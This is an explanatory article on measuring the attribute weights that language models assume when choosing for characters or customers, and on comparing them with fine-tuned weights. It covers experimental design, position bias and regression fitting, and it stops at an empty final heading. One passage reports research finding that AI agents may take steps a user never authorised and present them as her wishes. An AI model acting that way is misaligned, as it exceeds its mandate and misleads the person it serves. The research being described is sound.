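# The preferences language models assume for agents they were never trained on, and how to compare them with fine-tuned ones

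## What it means for a model to assume an agent's preferences

When someone asks a large language model (LLM) to choose for a person without saying what that person likes, the model still makes a choice. Over many such choices, its answers show a pattern, such as a preference for cheaper products or quieter rooms. Researchers can express this pattern as numbers and compare it with preferences they have deliberately trained into the same model.

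Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did both with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They asked, for example, which of two cereals Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, would prefer. The model gets five figures for each cereal (price, sugar and fibre would be natural ones) and must answer A or B. Nothing in the novel settles the choice, and nobody has told the model how much each figure matters to Valjean, so it has to make an assumption about that to answer.

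### From scores to a choice

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write it as

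$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting under the control of whoever runs the model. Suppose that only A and B are in play and that A's logit is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 about 88%. At temperature 0 it always answers A. Plunkett and colleagues used temperature 0, so each of their questions yields a bare letter, with no sign of whether the two cereals were nearly tied.

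Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a comparatively small set of examples, adjusting its internal parameters to make the answers in those examples more probable. These parameters, of which a large model has billions, are also called weights, but they are different from attribute weights. An attribute weight is a single number that represents how strongly, and in which direction, one feature of an option influences the choice.

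The fine-tuning examples in this line of work come from a simple rule. Each agent (the person or character on whose behalf the model chooses) has five attribute weights and takes whichever option has the larger weighted sum. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, who repeated the experiment on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, write the sum as

$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{x_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

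Here $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value on it. The fraction rescales $x_i$ to run from 0 at the bottom of the attribute's range to 1 at the top, so attributes measured in grams and dollars share one scale.

A simplified, invented agent has three weights: −80 on price, +50 on fibre and −30 on sugar. One cereal has values of 0.25 for price, 0.3 for fibre and 0.6 for sugar, so it scores −20 + 15 − 18 = −23. A more expensive, healthier cereal has values of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.2, so it scores −60 + 40 − 6 = −26, and the agent chooses the cheaper one. If the weight on sugar doubles to −60, the scores become −41 and −32, and the agent chooses the healthier one.

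An invented agent follows this rule by construction, but a model may not. Researchers can fit attribute weights to a model's answers, usually with a logistic regression. This gives the weighted sum that best reproduces those answers, though the network may be computing something quite different.

### Target, learned, reported and native weights

Plunkett and colleagues randomly drew five target weights between −100 and +100 for each of 100 agents, and assigned each agent a different kind of purchase, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. They generated 50 choices per agent that followed these weights and fine-tuned both models on the 5,000 examples. The weights never appeared in the examples.

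The learned weights are those implied by the fine-tuned model's choices between new options for Macbeth or Thor. They are close to the target weights but don't match them exactly. The reported weights are those the model gives when asked directly, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute. Atkinson and colleagues call these three quantities target, behavioural and reported preferences.

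The question about Jean Valjean concerns the native weights. Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 100 choices for each of 100 further agents, each with a new kind of purchase. None of these agents appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the experimenters did not write the weights implied by these choices into the examples.

Here, "native" means native with respect to one round of fine-tuning. Valjean is unseen only in the sense that the 5,000 examples leave him out. A character that famous will turn up many times in the vast body of human text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, then shapes the model again. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), separates the tendencies that developers instil on purpose, such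 as caution and politeness, from those that emerge unintentionally from the pretraining text. A native weight on sugar could come from either source, and we can't tell which from the model's choices alone.

The models that chose for Valjean had already been fine-tuned on preferences for Macbeth, Thor and the other 98 agents. Plunkett and colleagues describe the weights for new agents as unchanged by that training. This is plausible for a character and a product that the examples never mention, but it is an assumption, and checking it requires comparing these models' choices with the starting model's choices for the same agents.

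Native weights should also be easier to guess than target weights, which are drawn at random. A random draw is as likely to make Macbeth want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model without preference fine-tuning instead chooses by common sense, and that the same common sense informs its reports. If so, a model can describe its native weights fairly well just by knowing what people usually like.

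### Whose default it is

Asking a model which cereal Valjean would choose is a question about a named agent. To answer it, the model has to extend its information about him, which may be wrong, to a product he never encountered. The native weights of Plunkett and colleagues are default preferences of this kind, as are the choices that Atkinson and colleagues collected from Qwen3 models before any preference fine-tuning.

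When a shopper types "find me a good stapler", the model must choose for a real person whose tastes it knows almost nothing about. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a mock online shop. The prompt told the model that the customer had not specified any requirements, and it asked for a product that "would work well for a typical person". Each page showed eight products, and the researchers randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and positions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured lower prices and better ratings, but by very different amounts. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studies a similar case, in which the prompt gives a goal but names no buyer. For example, the model picks the drug that best improves a patient's outcome over five years, and must decide for itself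 how much safety counts against efficacy.

In other experiments, the model chooses for itself. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let two open-weight models choose which of two tasks to carry out. When the prompt specifies no character, the choices are those of what the researchers call the Assistant, the helpful persona that post-training makes the default. Cook and colleagues had models divide money between themselves and another party, and most offered a nearly even split.

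Some prompts leave unclear whether the model is choosing for itself or for someone else. Buchanan and Foster want to know how a model chooses for a client who has left a trade-off open, as the shopper did. But their prompt contains the phrases "Choose the portfolio you prefer" and "your annual financial portfolio", which, taken literally, refer to the model's own money. Their estimates of risk aversion could therefore apply to either case.

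The evidence suggests that the distinction matters. Cook and colleagues found that switching from first-person to third-person framing systematically shifted allocations. When Gilg and colleagues had a model play an evil character, the character's valuations of the tasks correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's ($r = -0.15$). The two sets of preferences are not wholly separate inside the network, since a linear readout of the model's internal activity, fitted to the Assistant's choices, still predicted the evil character's at $r = 0.24$. But we can't infer a model's preference weights for Valjean from its weights for itself, or assume that either set would govern a purchase for an unknown customer.

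### The dispute over the word "preference"

Plunkett and colleagues call the model's answers about Valjean "native beliefs" about what he would prefer. On this reading, the model has a belief about Valjean's preferences but no preference of its own about the cereal. A related position treats the answers as role-play. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that words like "believes" remain useful for a chatbot if one takes them to describe a character the system is simulating, or more exactly a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far. Cook and colleagues say more bluntly that "LLMs don't actually want anything".

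The best experimental support for the sceptics comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which starts from the premise that a creature normally works for what it wants. The experimenters used paired choices to find which outcomes each of seven models favoured. They then set writing tasks, such as a persuasive essay, and told the model that a sponsor would fund one of those outcomes if its text won a competition. The prospect of a favoured outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, produced no reliable improvement on any task in any model, although a plain instruction to try harder did. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the same work, even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not make the models write better than they did with nothing at stake.

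*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a contrasting philosophical view, interpretationism, to language models. Roughly, this view holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and acts rationally on them, explains its behaviour well, regardless of what the system is made of. Freedman and Toni provide evidence of this kind. They fitted attribute weights to a model's choices on one set of problems and used them to predict its choices on another. Across four model families, the predictions were right about 80% of the time. The weights also passed a sanity check in which the symmetry of a drug's packaging replaced one of the drug's attributes and was the main driver in under 2% of cases. Freedman and Toni use the modest term "superficial belief" for a stable local priority that shows in behaviour, whatever underlies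 it.

These two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The essay experiment concerns what a model would strive for, and a model that chooses fibre for Jean Valjean has no reason to strive for anything. The decision-rule view requires only that the same weights keep predicting new choices. This weaker claim can be tested, and it may fail when the format of the question changes. Buchanan and Foster found that their twelve models ranked portfolios consistently, but that adding a plainly inferior third option often changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from simple elicitation tasks do not consistently account for how models behave in strategic games.

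Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly because post-training often teaches models to deny having preferences, and a question about Macbeth avoids triggering the denial. Characters also helped to keep the 100 kinds of purchase distinct. The team has since run similar experiments without characters, instructing the model about its own choices, and reports similar results. The method therefore does not seem to depend on role-play, but these results do not show whether the weights a model uses for its own choices resemble those it uses for Valjean's.

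The sceptics' talk of beliefs makes clear that a model can be mistaken about somebody, which talk of decision rules can hide. The model can be wrong about a customer's taste in cereal, but not about Valjean's, because there is no fact about which cereal Valjean likes.

### What the model supplies when a person delegates

Buchanan and Foster make the practical case in economic terms. A principal, the person who hands over a decision, cannot specify in advance how to settle every trade-off it will involve. The model fills in whatever she leaves out. Even a model that reasons well can do this badly from her point of view, because analysis alone cannot determine the right balance between conflicting goals.

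Better instructions help some people, but many convey their preferences more accurately through choices, even in a setting as narrow as lotteries. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent. One agent received the choices and another the prompt. About half the subjects conveyed their preferences better through their choices and a quarter through the prompt, with no difference for the rest.

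Instead of assuming a user's preferences, a model could ask about them. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five models as shopping assistants and found that all of them did well when given the customer's full preferences. None did as well when it had to talk to a customer who had not worked those preferences out. A model may also fail to recognise that it needs to ask. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences settle an action from cases where they do not. An agent built on such a model may take a step the user never authorised and present it as what she wanted.

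The product a customer gets then depends on which model she uses. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, models received the same instruction and chose from the same eight fitness watches. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially from some products to others, even though customers' preferences had not changed.

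## Designing the choices

Market researchers developed most of this method decades before anyone applied it to a language model. In conjoint analysis, a respondent chooses repeatedly between made-up products, and the researcher infers from the choices how much each feature matters. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which describes a software platform for such studies, defines a design by its attributes and the levels, or values, that each attribute can take. A model doesn't tire as people do, so a researcher can ask it thousands of questions. The researcher must also decide whom the model is choosing for and what form its answer may take.

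### The materials of the 2025 experiment

Plunkett and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate the characters, products and attributes for their 100 unseen agents, then lightly edited the lists by hand. They ran each of the 100 choices per agent in a fresh conversation.

The fresh conversations keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user. The models were willing to pay more for a room's features when the prompt included the user's past choices of expensive rooms, and less when the past choices were cheap rooms. A model that could see its own earlier answers might follow them in the same way.

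One of the prompts of Plunkett and colleagues concerns Jason Bourne, the amnesiac assassin of Robert Ludlum's thrillers, and central vacuum systems, which are built into a house. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) gives the model the job of making "hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people or characters". The question itself starts with the label "DECISION TASK" and an order to answer "A" or "B" and never anything else. It then asks the model to imagine being Bourne and choose between these two systems:

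| Attribute | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Suction power | 597 air watts | 926 air watts |
| Noise level | 68 decibels | 65 decibels |
| Dirt capacity | 5 gallons | 3 gallons |
| Hose reach | 45 feet | 31 feet |
| Filtration efficiency | 97% | 95% |

Option B is stronger and quieter, but it has 14 feet less hose, two gallons less capacity and slightly less filtration. Plunkett and colleagues used the same template for the agents in the fine-tuning data and for the unseen ones, so a difference between learned and native weights can't come from the wording.

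### Choosing the agent

A famous character's biography may suggest conflicting preferences. Jean Valjean goes to prison for stealing bread and later becomes a wealthy factory owner, so a model could treat him as thrifty or generous, depending on which part of the novel influences it more. An invented name has no biography, but it may still suggest a sex, nationality or age. Testing several names with the same product would show how much these associations matter.

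Reusens and colleagues used only a placeholder, "the user", and told the model that the user relied on it to make all decisions. This comes closest to the shopper who asks for a good stapler and says nothing else. But asking the model about a hundred such users may be no different from asking one respondent a hundred times. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built simulated customers from the posts of 200 Reddit users. Without the posts, the simulated customers gave similar answers regardless of whom they represented.

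A researcher can also describe the agent, but the description may state the preference being measured. One user in the hotel study was a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". If the model then weights price heavily, that shows it followed an instruction. Describing the user only as a student would test what the model assumes about students.

Other characters are the natural comparison for fine-tuned ones, because the two sets then differ less in ways other than training. Plunkett and colleagues gave each character a different product, which produces a wide range of weights (500 per model). Determining whether a weight belongs to the character or the product requires a different design.

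### Attributes and their ranges

When GPT-4o helps write the list of attributes and then makes the choices, the list will tend to contain what GPT-4o associates with the product. That does little harm in a comparison of native and learned weights, but it matters more in a test of how well the model would serve real customers, who may care about something the list omits. Reusens and colleagues took their attributes from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, whose managers had helped choose the attributes. Xuan and colleagues consulted a product planner at a monitor company.

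The weighted sum rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, so an attribute's weight measures the effect of moving across its whole range. If noise runs from 60 to 70 decibels, its weight is the value of a 10-decibel change. If it runs from 50 to 70, the weight is about twice as large relative to the others, even though the model's preference per decibel hasn't changed. Weights are therefore comparable between two models only if both chose from the same ranges. A very narrow range may leave an attribute with no visible influence, and a very wide one produces absurd products. Allouah and colleagues made the changes in price, rating and review count in their mock shop large enough to affect the choice but small enough to keep the products recognisable.

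For some attributes, such as price, nearly everyone prefers the same direction. A negative weight on price therefore reveals little about what the model assumes of Bourne in particular. Only the size of the weight is informative, though the sign is still useful as a check. Reusens and colleagues dropped four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because the models repeatedly picked the first room whatever it offered or made choices that implied a preference for higher prices. Dropping them was reasonable, since a willingness to pay computed from such answers is meaningless, but it means that the study's evidence for sensible trade-offs comes only from models already screened for them.

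Many buyers like high ceilings, but some prefer a cosy room that is cheap to heat, so a model choosing for Macbeth has to assume which he would prefer. Attributes like this, on which buyers' tastes differ in direction, reveal more about an assumed preference, provided that the researcher fits each agent separately. Across their 200 simulated customers, Xuan and colleagues found almost no weight on whether a monitor was ultrawide, which could mean that nobody cared or that opposite tastes cancelled out.

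All five of Bourne's attributes have an obvious good direction, so common sense is enough to report the sign of every weight correctly. Including some attributes without an obvious good direction makes the later comparison with reported weights a harder test. It also helps to include an attribute that should not matter, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, which Freedman and Toni used in one of their control conditions, because its estimated weight gives an idea of how large a weight can arise from noise.

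### Which pairs to ask about

If one vacuum is quieter and roomier than another, with stronger suction, a longer reach and better filtering, any buyer who wants these things will pick it. We can't learn from her choice whether she cares mostly about noise or mostly about suction. Buchanan and Foster gave seven open-weight models 1,260 such comparisons between portfolios, and the models chose the better portfolio every time. A few of these pairs are useful for checking that a model understands the task, but we learn almost nothing about trade-offs from them.

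The more attributes the options have, the less often one option beats the other on all of them by chance. If the values are random and independent, this happens in half of all pairs with two attributes, but in only one pair in 16 with five, or about six of the 100 choices per agent. Buchanan and Foster, whose portfolios have two attributes, and Freedman and Toni, who used four, excluded such pairs from their estimates.

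Even a real trade-off can be too lopsided to be useful. Buchanan and Foster score a portfolio as

$$V=\mu-\beta R$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $R$ is the average squared return (the square of $\mu$ plus the square of the standard deviation) and $\beta$ is the model's aversion to risk. A model prefers the riskier portfolio if $\beta$ is below $\Delta\mu/\Delta R$, the difference in return divided by the difference in $R$. The example they use to introduce the task offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The dividing line is then 7/419, or about 0.017. Their estimates of $\beta$ for the twelve models run from about 0.003 to 0.011, so this formula has all twelve choosing the riskier portfolio, and the question doesn't separate them. Changing the second portfolio to 10% with a standard deviation of 30% moves the line to about 0.006,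 with eight models on one side and four on the other.

The same principle holds when the researcher samples a model's answers repeatedly. The information in an answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing A. For the same differences between the options, a pair that splits the answers evenly gives about five times as much information per answer as one on which the model chooses A 95% of the time.

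Correlated attributes cause a different problem. In real property listings, larger condos cost more. A model that keeps choosing the larger and more expensive condo may care a great deal about space or very little about money, and more listings of the same kind won't settle it. For two attributes, Buchanan and Foster measure how well a set of pairs avoids this with the determinant

$$\overline{\Delta\mu^2}\;\overline{\Delta R^2}-\left(\overline{\Delta\mu\,\Delta R}\right)^2$$

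where a bar means the average over all pairs. The first term grows as the options differ more on each attribute, and the second subtracts the extent to which the differences move together. If one difference is always the same multiple of the other, the result is zero, and no number of choices can separate the two weights.

A D-optimal design is a set of pairs that makes this determinant as large as possible. Buchanan and Foster approximated it by repeatedly adding the pair that raised the determinant most. They particularly needed such a design because their options had only two attributes. Removing the pairs in which one option is better on both attributes leaves pairs in which higher return always comes with higher risk, so fixing the first problem causes the second. With five attributes, this effect is slight.

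They also tried random pairs from the same pool. The estimates of the trade-off $\beta$ stayed within about 12% of the D-optimal ones for all seven open-weight models. The estimates of how sharply a model responds to a given difference in score changed more, rising by 7% to 47%, and their standard errors were two to six times as large in six of the seven models.

For 100 agents with 100 different products, random pairs are a sensible default. Atkinson and colleagues draw each attribute value uniformly from its range, which makes the attributes uncorrelated on average. In a small sample, the attributes will still be correlated by chance, typically at about ±0.1 with 100 pairs and ±0.26 with 16, the number Atkinson and colleagues used per character. If you can ask only a few questions, a planned design gets more information from each one. Xuan and colleagues needed only 16 questions for five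 two-level attributes, because each question paired a monitor with its opposite on all five.

Buchanan and Foster also describe a two-stage version, in which a broad first batch gives rough weights and a second batch concentrates on pairs that are nearly tied under those weights. They did not use it for their main results because they wanted to give every model the same menus. Comparing native and fine-tuned weights also requires using the same menus, since pairs that are close for one model may be lopsided for the other.

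### Asking in both orders

Language models often lean towards an option because of its label or place in the list. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found such a lean towards the first product. The usual remedy is to ask about every pair twice, with the options swapped the second time. A researcher who can read the logits can then separate the lean from the preference. Suppose a model's logits favour Bourne's stronger vacuum by 2 and whichever option is first by 1. The first option then leads by 3 when it is the stronger vacuum and by −1 when it is the other one. Half the difference between these figures is the preference, 2, and half their sum is the lean, 1.

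At temperature 0, the researcher sees only the letter the model chooses. A model that answers A in both orders has chosen by position, and the pair counts as a near tie at best. The results for each order need to be recorded separately, because averaging them can mislead. As *A Cue's Hidden Price* points out, a model that always takes the first product gives each product an average share of one half, just like a model with no preference.

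Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of questions. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which had four models choose between personal qualities, needed 31,744 responses to cover 496 pairs in both orders under eight configurations. Showing random pairs in a single order takes half as many questions and doesn't systematically favour any attribute, since the better value is equally likely to come first or second. But the researcher then can't tell, for a given pair, whether the model chose the vacuum itself or the letter that labelled it. Near-tied pairs are the most informative, and they are also the ones that position is most likely to decide, so a researcher with 100 questions should probably ask about 50 pairs in both orders rather than 100 pairs in one. Freedman and Toni also varied the order of the attributes within each option, which gave them four versions of every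 problem.

### One letter or reasoning first

A one-letter answer takes little compute to generate and is easy to score. With open-weight models, the researcher can also measure how strong the preference is by reading the probabilities of A and B directly. Atkinson and colleagues do this with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off, so they can tell a 98% choice from a 52% one. When the probabilities are hidden, the researcher can approximate them by sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature. Buchanan and Foster asked GPT-4o each estimation question 20 times at temperature 1.

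The drawback of asking for a single letter is that many current models reason before they answer, so a customer who delegates a purchase will usually get a choice made after reasoning. Buchanan and Foster describe what they measure as the preference a model has before it reasons. When they had four small models explain themselves first, estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The right format depends on how people will use the model, and neither gives the true preference. For a comparison with reported weights, the single letter has a clear advantage, because a model that writes "Bourne would value silence" before choosing has already stated a weight, and its choice may follow from that statement.

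The format also limits which models researchers can study. Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family because it doesn't allow temperature 0, and Buchanan and Foster studied only models that answer without reasoning.

Xuan and colleagues found that simulated customers followed instructions best and answered most consistently when they chose between two products, rather than ranking products or choosing from a larger set.

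### Refusals and invalid answers

Some models decline to choose, choose both options or write a paragraph instead. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, tries to prevent this with a system prompt stating that "a valid response ALWAYS exists and MUST be generated". This instruction gets more answers but hides how often the model would have declined to guess. Running a small batch without it would give an estimate of that rate.

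Buchanan and Foster exclude invalid answers from their estimates and report their frequency separately. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. Some of this may be harmless formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter, so they count variants such as a lower-case "a" as A. When working from probabilities, the researcher should record the probability on other tokens before rescaling the probabilities of A and B to add up to 1.

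The log should record the raw text of every answer, the agent, the pair, the order of the options and the reason for any exclusion, with refusals separate from formatting errors. Researchers should set the exclusion rules before the run and mark any repeated questions. Exclusions are rarely random. If a model refuses mainly when two options are close, dropping the refusals removes the most informative pairs, and if it refuses mainly for certain agents, the average over agents no longer represents the original list.

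## Estimating the weights from choices

For each agent, researchers now have a list of pairs of options and the model's answer to each pair. To estimate the five attribute weights, they assume a formula that gives the probability of answering A as a function of the weights, then find the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

### From two vacuum cleaners to a probability

The calculation starts with the difference between the two options on each attribute, divided by that attribute's range:

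$$d_i=\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of options A and B on attribute $i$. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the products gives

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i d_i$$

This sum is the score of A minus the score of B under the weighted-sum rule that generated the fine-tuning examples. A logistic function then turns $s$ into a probability:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

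If the options score equally, $s$ is 0 and the model answers A half the time. At $s=3$ it answers A about 95% of the time.

One example is the choice between two vacuum systems for Jason Bourne. The differences between the systems come from Plunkett and colleagues' prompt, but the ranges and weights below are assumed for illustration.

| Attribute | A minus B | Assumed range | $d_i$ | Assumed weight | Product |
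|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | −329 | 600 | −0.548 | 2 | −1.097 |
| Noise level (decibels) | 3 | 20 | 0.150 | −1 | −0.150 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 2 | 7 | 0.286 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 14 | 30 | 0.467 | 0.5 | 0.233 |
| Filtration (percentage points) | 2 | 10 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

The products add up to about −0.67, so the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{0.67})$, or about 0.34. A model with these weights would choose B, the stronger system, about two times in three.

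Dividing an attribute's weight by its range gives the value of one natural unit. An extra air watt adds 2/600 and an extra decibel subtracts 1/20, so for this model, 15 more air watts offset one more decibel. Fitting works backwards, estimating the unknown weights from the known differences and answers.

### Softmax as a random-utility model

Economists have used this formula to model people's choices since the 1970s. In a random-utility model, each option has a systematic utility plus a random part, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Daniel McFadden showed in 1972 that the formula follows if the random parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. For people, this distribution is an assumption, and the systematic utility can't be observed directly.

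Buchanan and Foster point out that for a one-token answer from a language model, the same formula holds exactly. To see why, suppose that we add a random amount $\tau\epsilon_i$ to each token's logit $u_i$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\epsilon_i$ has the Gumbel distribution $F(\epsilon)=\exp(-e^{-\epsilon})$. The model then outputs whichever token has the highest total. Token $i$ wins if, for every other token $j$,

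$$\epsilon_j<\epsilon_i+\frac{u_i-u_j}{\tau}$$

For a given $\epsilon_i$, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities for each $j$. Averaging the product over all values of $\epsilon_i$, with the substitution $t=e^{-\epsilon_i}$, leaves a simple integral:

$$P(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt=\frac{1}{K},\qquad K=\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

The result, $1/K$, is the softmax formula. Sampling a token from the softmax therefore gives the same probabilities as adding Gumbel noise to the logits and taking the largest. When we consider only answers of A or B, the other tokens cancel out:

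$$P(A\mid A\text{ or }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}}$$

This is the logistic formula again, with the logit gap divided by the temperature in place of $s$.

The equivalence covers only the last step, from logits to an answer. It doesn't specify how the logits depend on attributes such as suction and noise. To estimate the attribute weights, researchers must still assume that the gap between the logits is a weighted sum of the differences in the five attributes.

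The random part also covers less for a language model than it does in a study of human shoppers, where it includes everything the researcher failed to measure, such as a bad experience with a similar vacuum. For a language model, it is only the sampling noise at the final step. Any other departure from the weighted sum is in the logits, so it will recur each time the researcher sends the same prompt.

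### Three ways to fit the weights

Plunkett and colleagues had only the letters the models answered with. They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression for each agent, with a standard-normal prior (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) on every weight. The prior pulls the estimates towards zero, more strongly when there are few choices. They used 100 choices for each unseen agent and 50 new choices for each agent in the fine-tuning data, so the native weights are estimated from twice as many choices per agent as the learned weights.

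Atkinson and colleagues used the probabilities of A and B as soft labels. If Qwen3 gives A a probability of 98%, the pair enters the regression twice with the same attribute differences, once as a choice of A that counts for 0.98 and once as a choice of B that counts for 0.02. They also added a ridge penalty equal to half the sum of the squared weights. A standard-normal prior has the same effect on the most probable estimate, so both teams pull their weights towards zero by the same rule. Atkinson and colleagues then rescaled each character's weights so that the largest has a magnitude of 100.

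Buchanan and Foster skip the logistic function when they can read the logits. They take the logit gap, corrected for position bias, and fit an ordinary least-squares regression of it on the attribute differences. With their two attributes, return and risk, the equation is

$$\Delta z=\theta_1\,\Delta\mu+\theta_2\,\Delta R$$

where $\Delta z$ is the corrected gap, $\theta_1$ is the weight on return and $\theta_2$ is the weight on risk. The risk aversion $\beta$ is then $-\theta_2/\theta_1$. For closed models such as GPT-4o, they sampled each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order, which makes 16,000 answers per model, and fitted a logistic regression to the counts.

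| | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues | Buchanan and Foster, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from each pair | One letter | Probabilities of A and B | Logit gap in both orders |
| Number of pairs | 100 per unseen agent, 50 per trained agent | 16 per agent | Up to 680 per model |
| Regression | Logistic | Logistic | Least squares |
| Pull towards zero | Standard-normal prior | Ridge penalty | None |
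| Main result | Five weights | Five weights, largest set to 100 | Ratio of two weights |

At temperature 1, the log odds of A equal the logit gap, so probabilities and logits contain the same information about a pair. But logistic regression gives most influence to near ties, while least squares gives most influence to pairs with large differences. If the gap were exactly a weighted sum, both regressions would find the same weights, apart from the effect of the penalty.

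The portfolio results suggest that the weighted sum isn't exact. With D-optimal pairs, it accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of the seven open-weight models. With random pairs, it accounted for 48% to 71%. Sampling noise can't explain the fall, because the logits are fixed for a given prompt. Part of the fall occurs because D-optimal pairs differ more, which gives the attributes more variation to explain. But the models also responded more sharply to a given difference in the random pairs, as we would expect if the logit gap levelled off as the options moved further apart. A good fit on one set of pairs is therefore weak evidence that the weighted sum holds for another.

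Position bias has to be modelled separately, or it can distort the estimated weights. A regression can account for a constant lean towards A with an intercept, a term that doesn't depend on the attributes. Atkinson and colleagues fit no intercept, so a lean changes the weights instead. In 16 random pairs, an attribute's values will by chance be somewhat higher in A than in B, or the reverse. A lean of one logit then shifts a typical weight by about 0.6 in an arbitrary direction, before the penalty shrinks it. Buchanan and Foster measured a lean of 1.4 logits in Qwen3 14B, one of the models in both studies, though on portfolios rather than consumer goods. Fine-tuning on examples in which A and B are equally often correct may well reduce the lean. The problem would then mostly affect estimates of native weights from the starting model.

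### How many choices are enough

The precision of a weight depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the weight moves away from its best value. In a logistic regression, each choice contributes $p(1-p)\,d_i^2$ to the information about weight $i$, where $p$ is the probability of answering A. If the attribute values are uniform over their ranges, each has a variance of 1/12 after rescaling, and the difference between two has a variance of 1/6. With the weights assumed for Bourne, $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.2 over random pairs. The standard error after $n$ choices is then about

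$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\times 0.2\times\frac{1}{6}}}$$

With 100 choices, the standard error of each estimated weight is 0.55, larger than the assumed weights on capacity and hose reach. A standard-normal prior adds as much information as 30 choices, so it shrinks the estimate from 100 choices toward zero by about a quarter.

| Choices per agent | Standard error | Share of the estimate left after the prior | Chance of the wrong sign for a true weight of 0.5 |
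|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 35% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.77 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 77% | 18% |
| 750 | 0.20 | 96% | Under 1% |

These figures are rough, and they assume that the model samples its answers at temperature 1 and that the weighted sum is correct. With 100 letters from one agent, the assumed weight of 2 on suction would stand out clearly, but the estimated weight on hose reach would have the wrong sign nearly one time in five. A study with 100 agents can still find a clear overall pattern, because the errors partly average out over the 500 weights.

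Shrinkage is less harmful than it may look from the table. If every weight shrinks by the same proportion, their ratios and their correlations with other sets of weights don't change, and rescaling the largest weight to 100 removes the shrinkage. But in 16 random pairs, some attributes will vary more than others by chance, and the penalty shrinks the weights on those attributes less. One attribute might keep 27% of its weight and another 41%, and no single multiplier can correct both. Rescaling also passes any error in the largest weight to the other four.

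Sixteen pairs give a much more precise estimate when the researcher can read probabilities or logits, because these have no sampling noise. The remaining error comes from variation in the logit gap that the weighted sum doesn't explain. If the sum accounts for about 63% of the variation, as it did for several models in the random portfolio pairs, a least-squares fit to 16 logit gaps has a standard error of about 0.6, close to that of an estimate from 100 letters. The standard error of 1.4 in the table therefore does not apply to the study by Atkinson and colleagues, although the shrinkage does.

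A researcher who has only letters can also pool agents with a hierarchical regression. It estimates each agent's weights and their spread across agents, and uses that spread in place of a fixed prior. This makes better use of the data when the attributes are the same for every agent. It is less useful when each character chooses a different type of product, since there is little reason to expect Bourne's weight on suction to resemble Macbeth's weight on ceiling height.

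### What temperature 0 does to the scale

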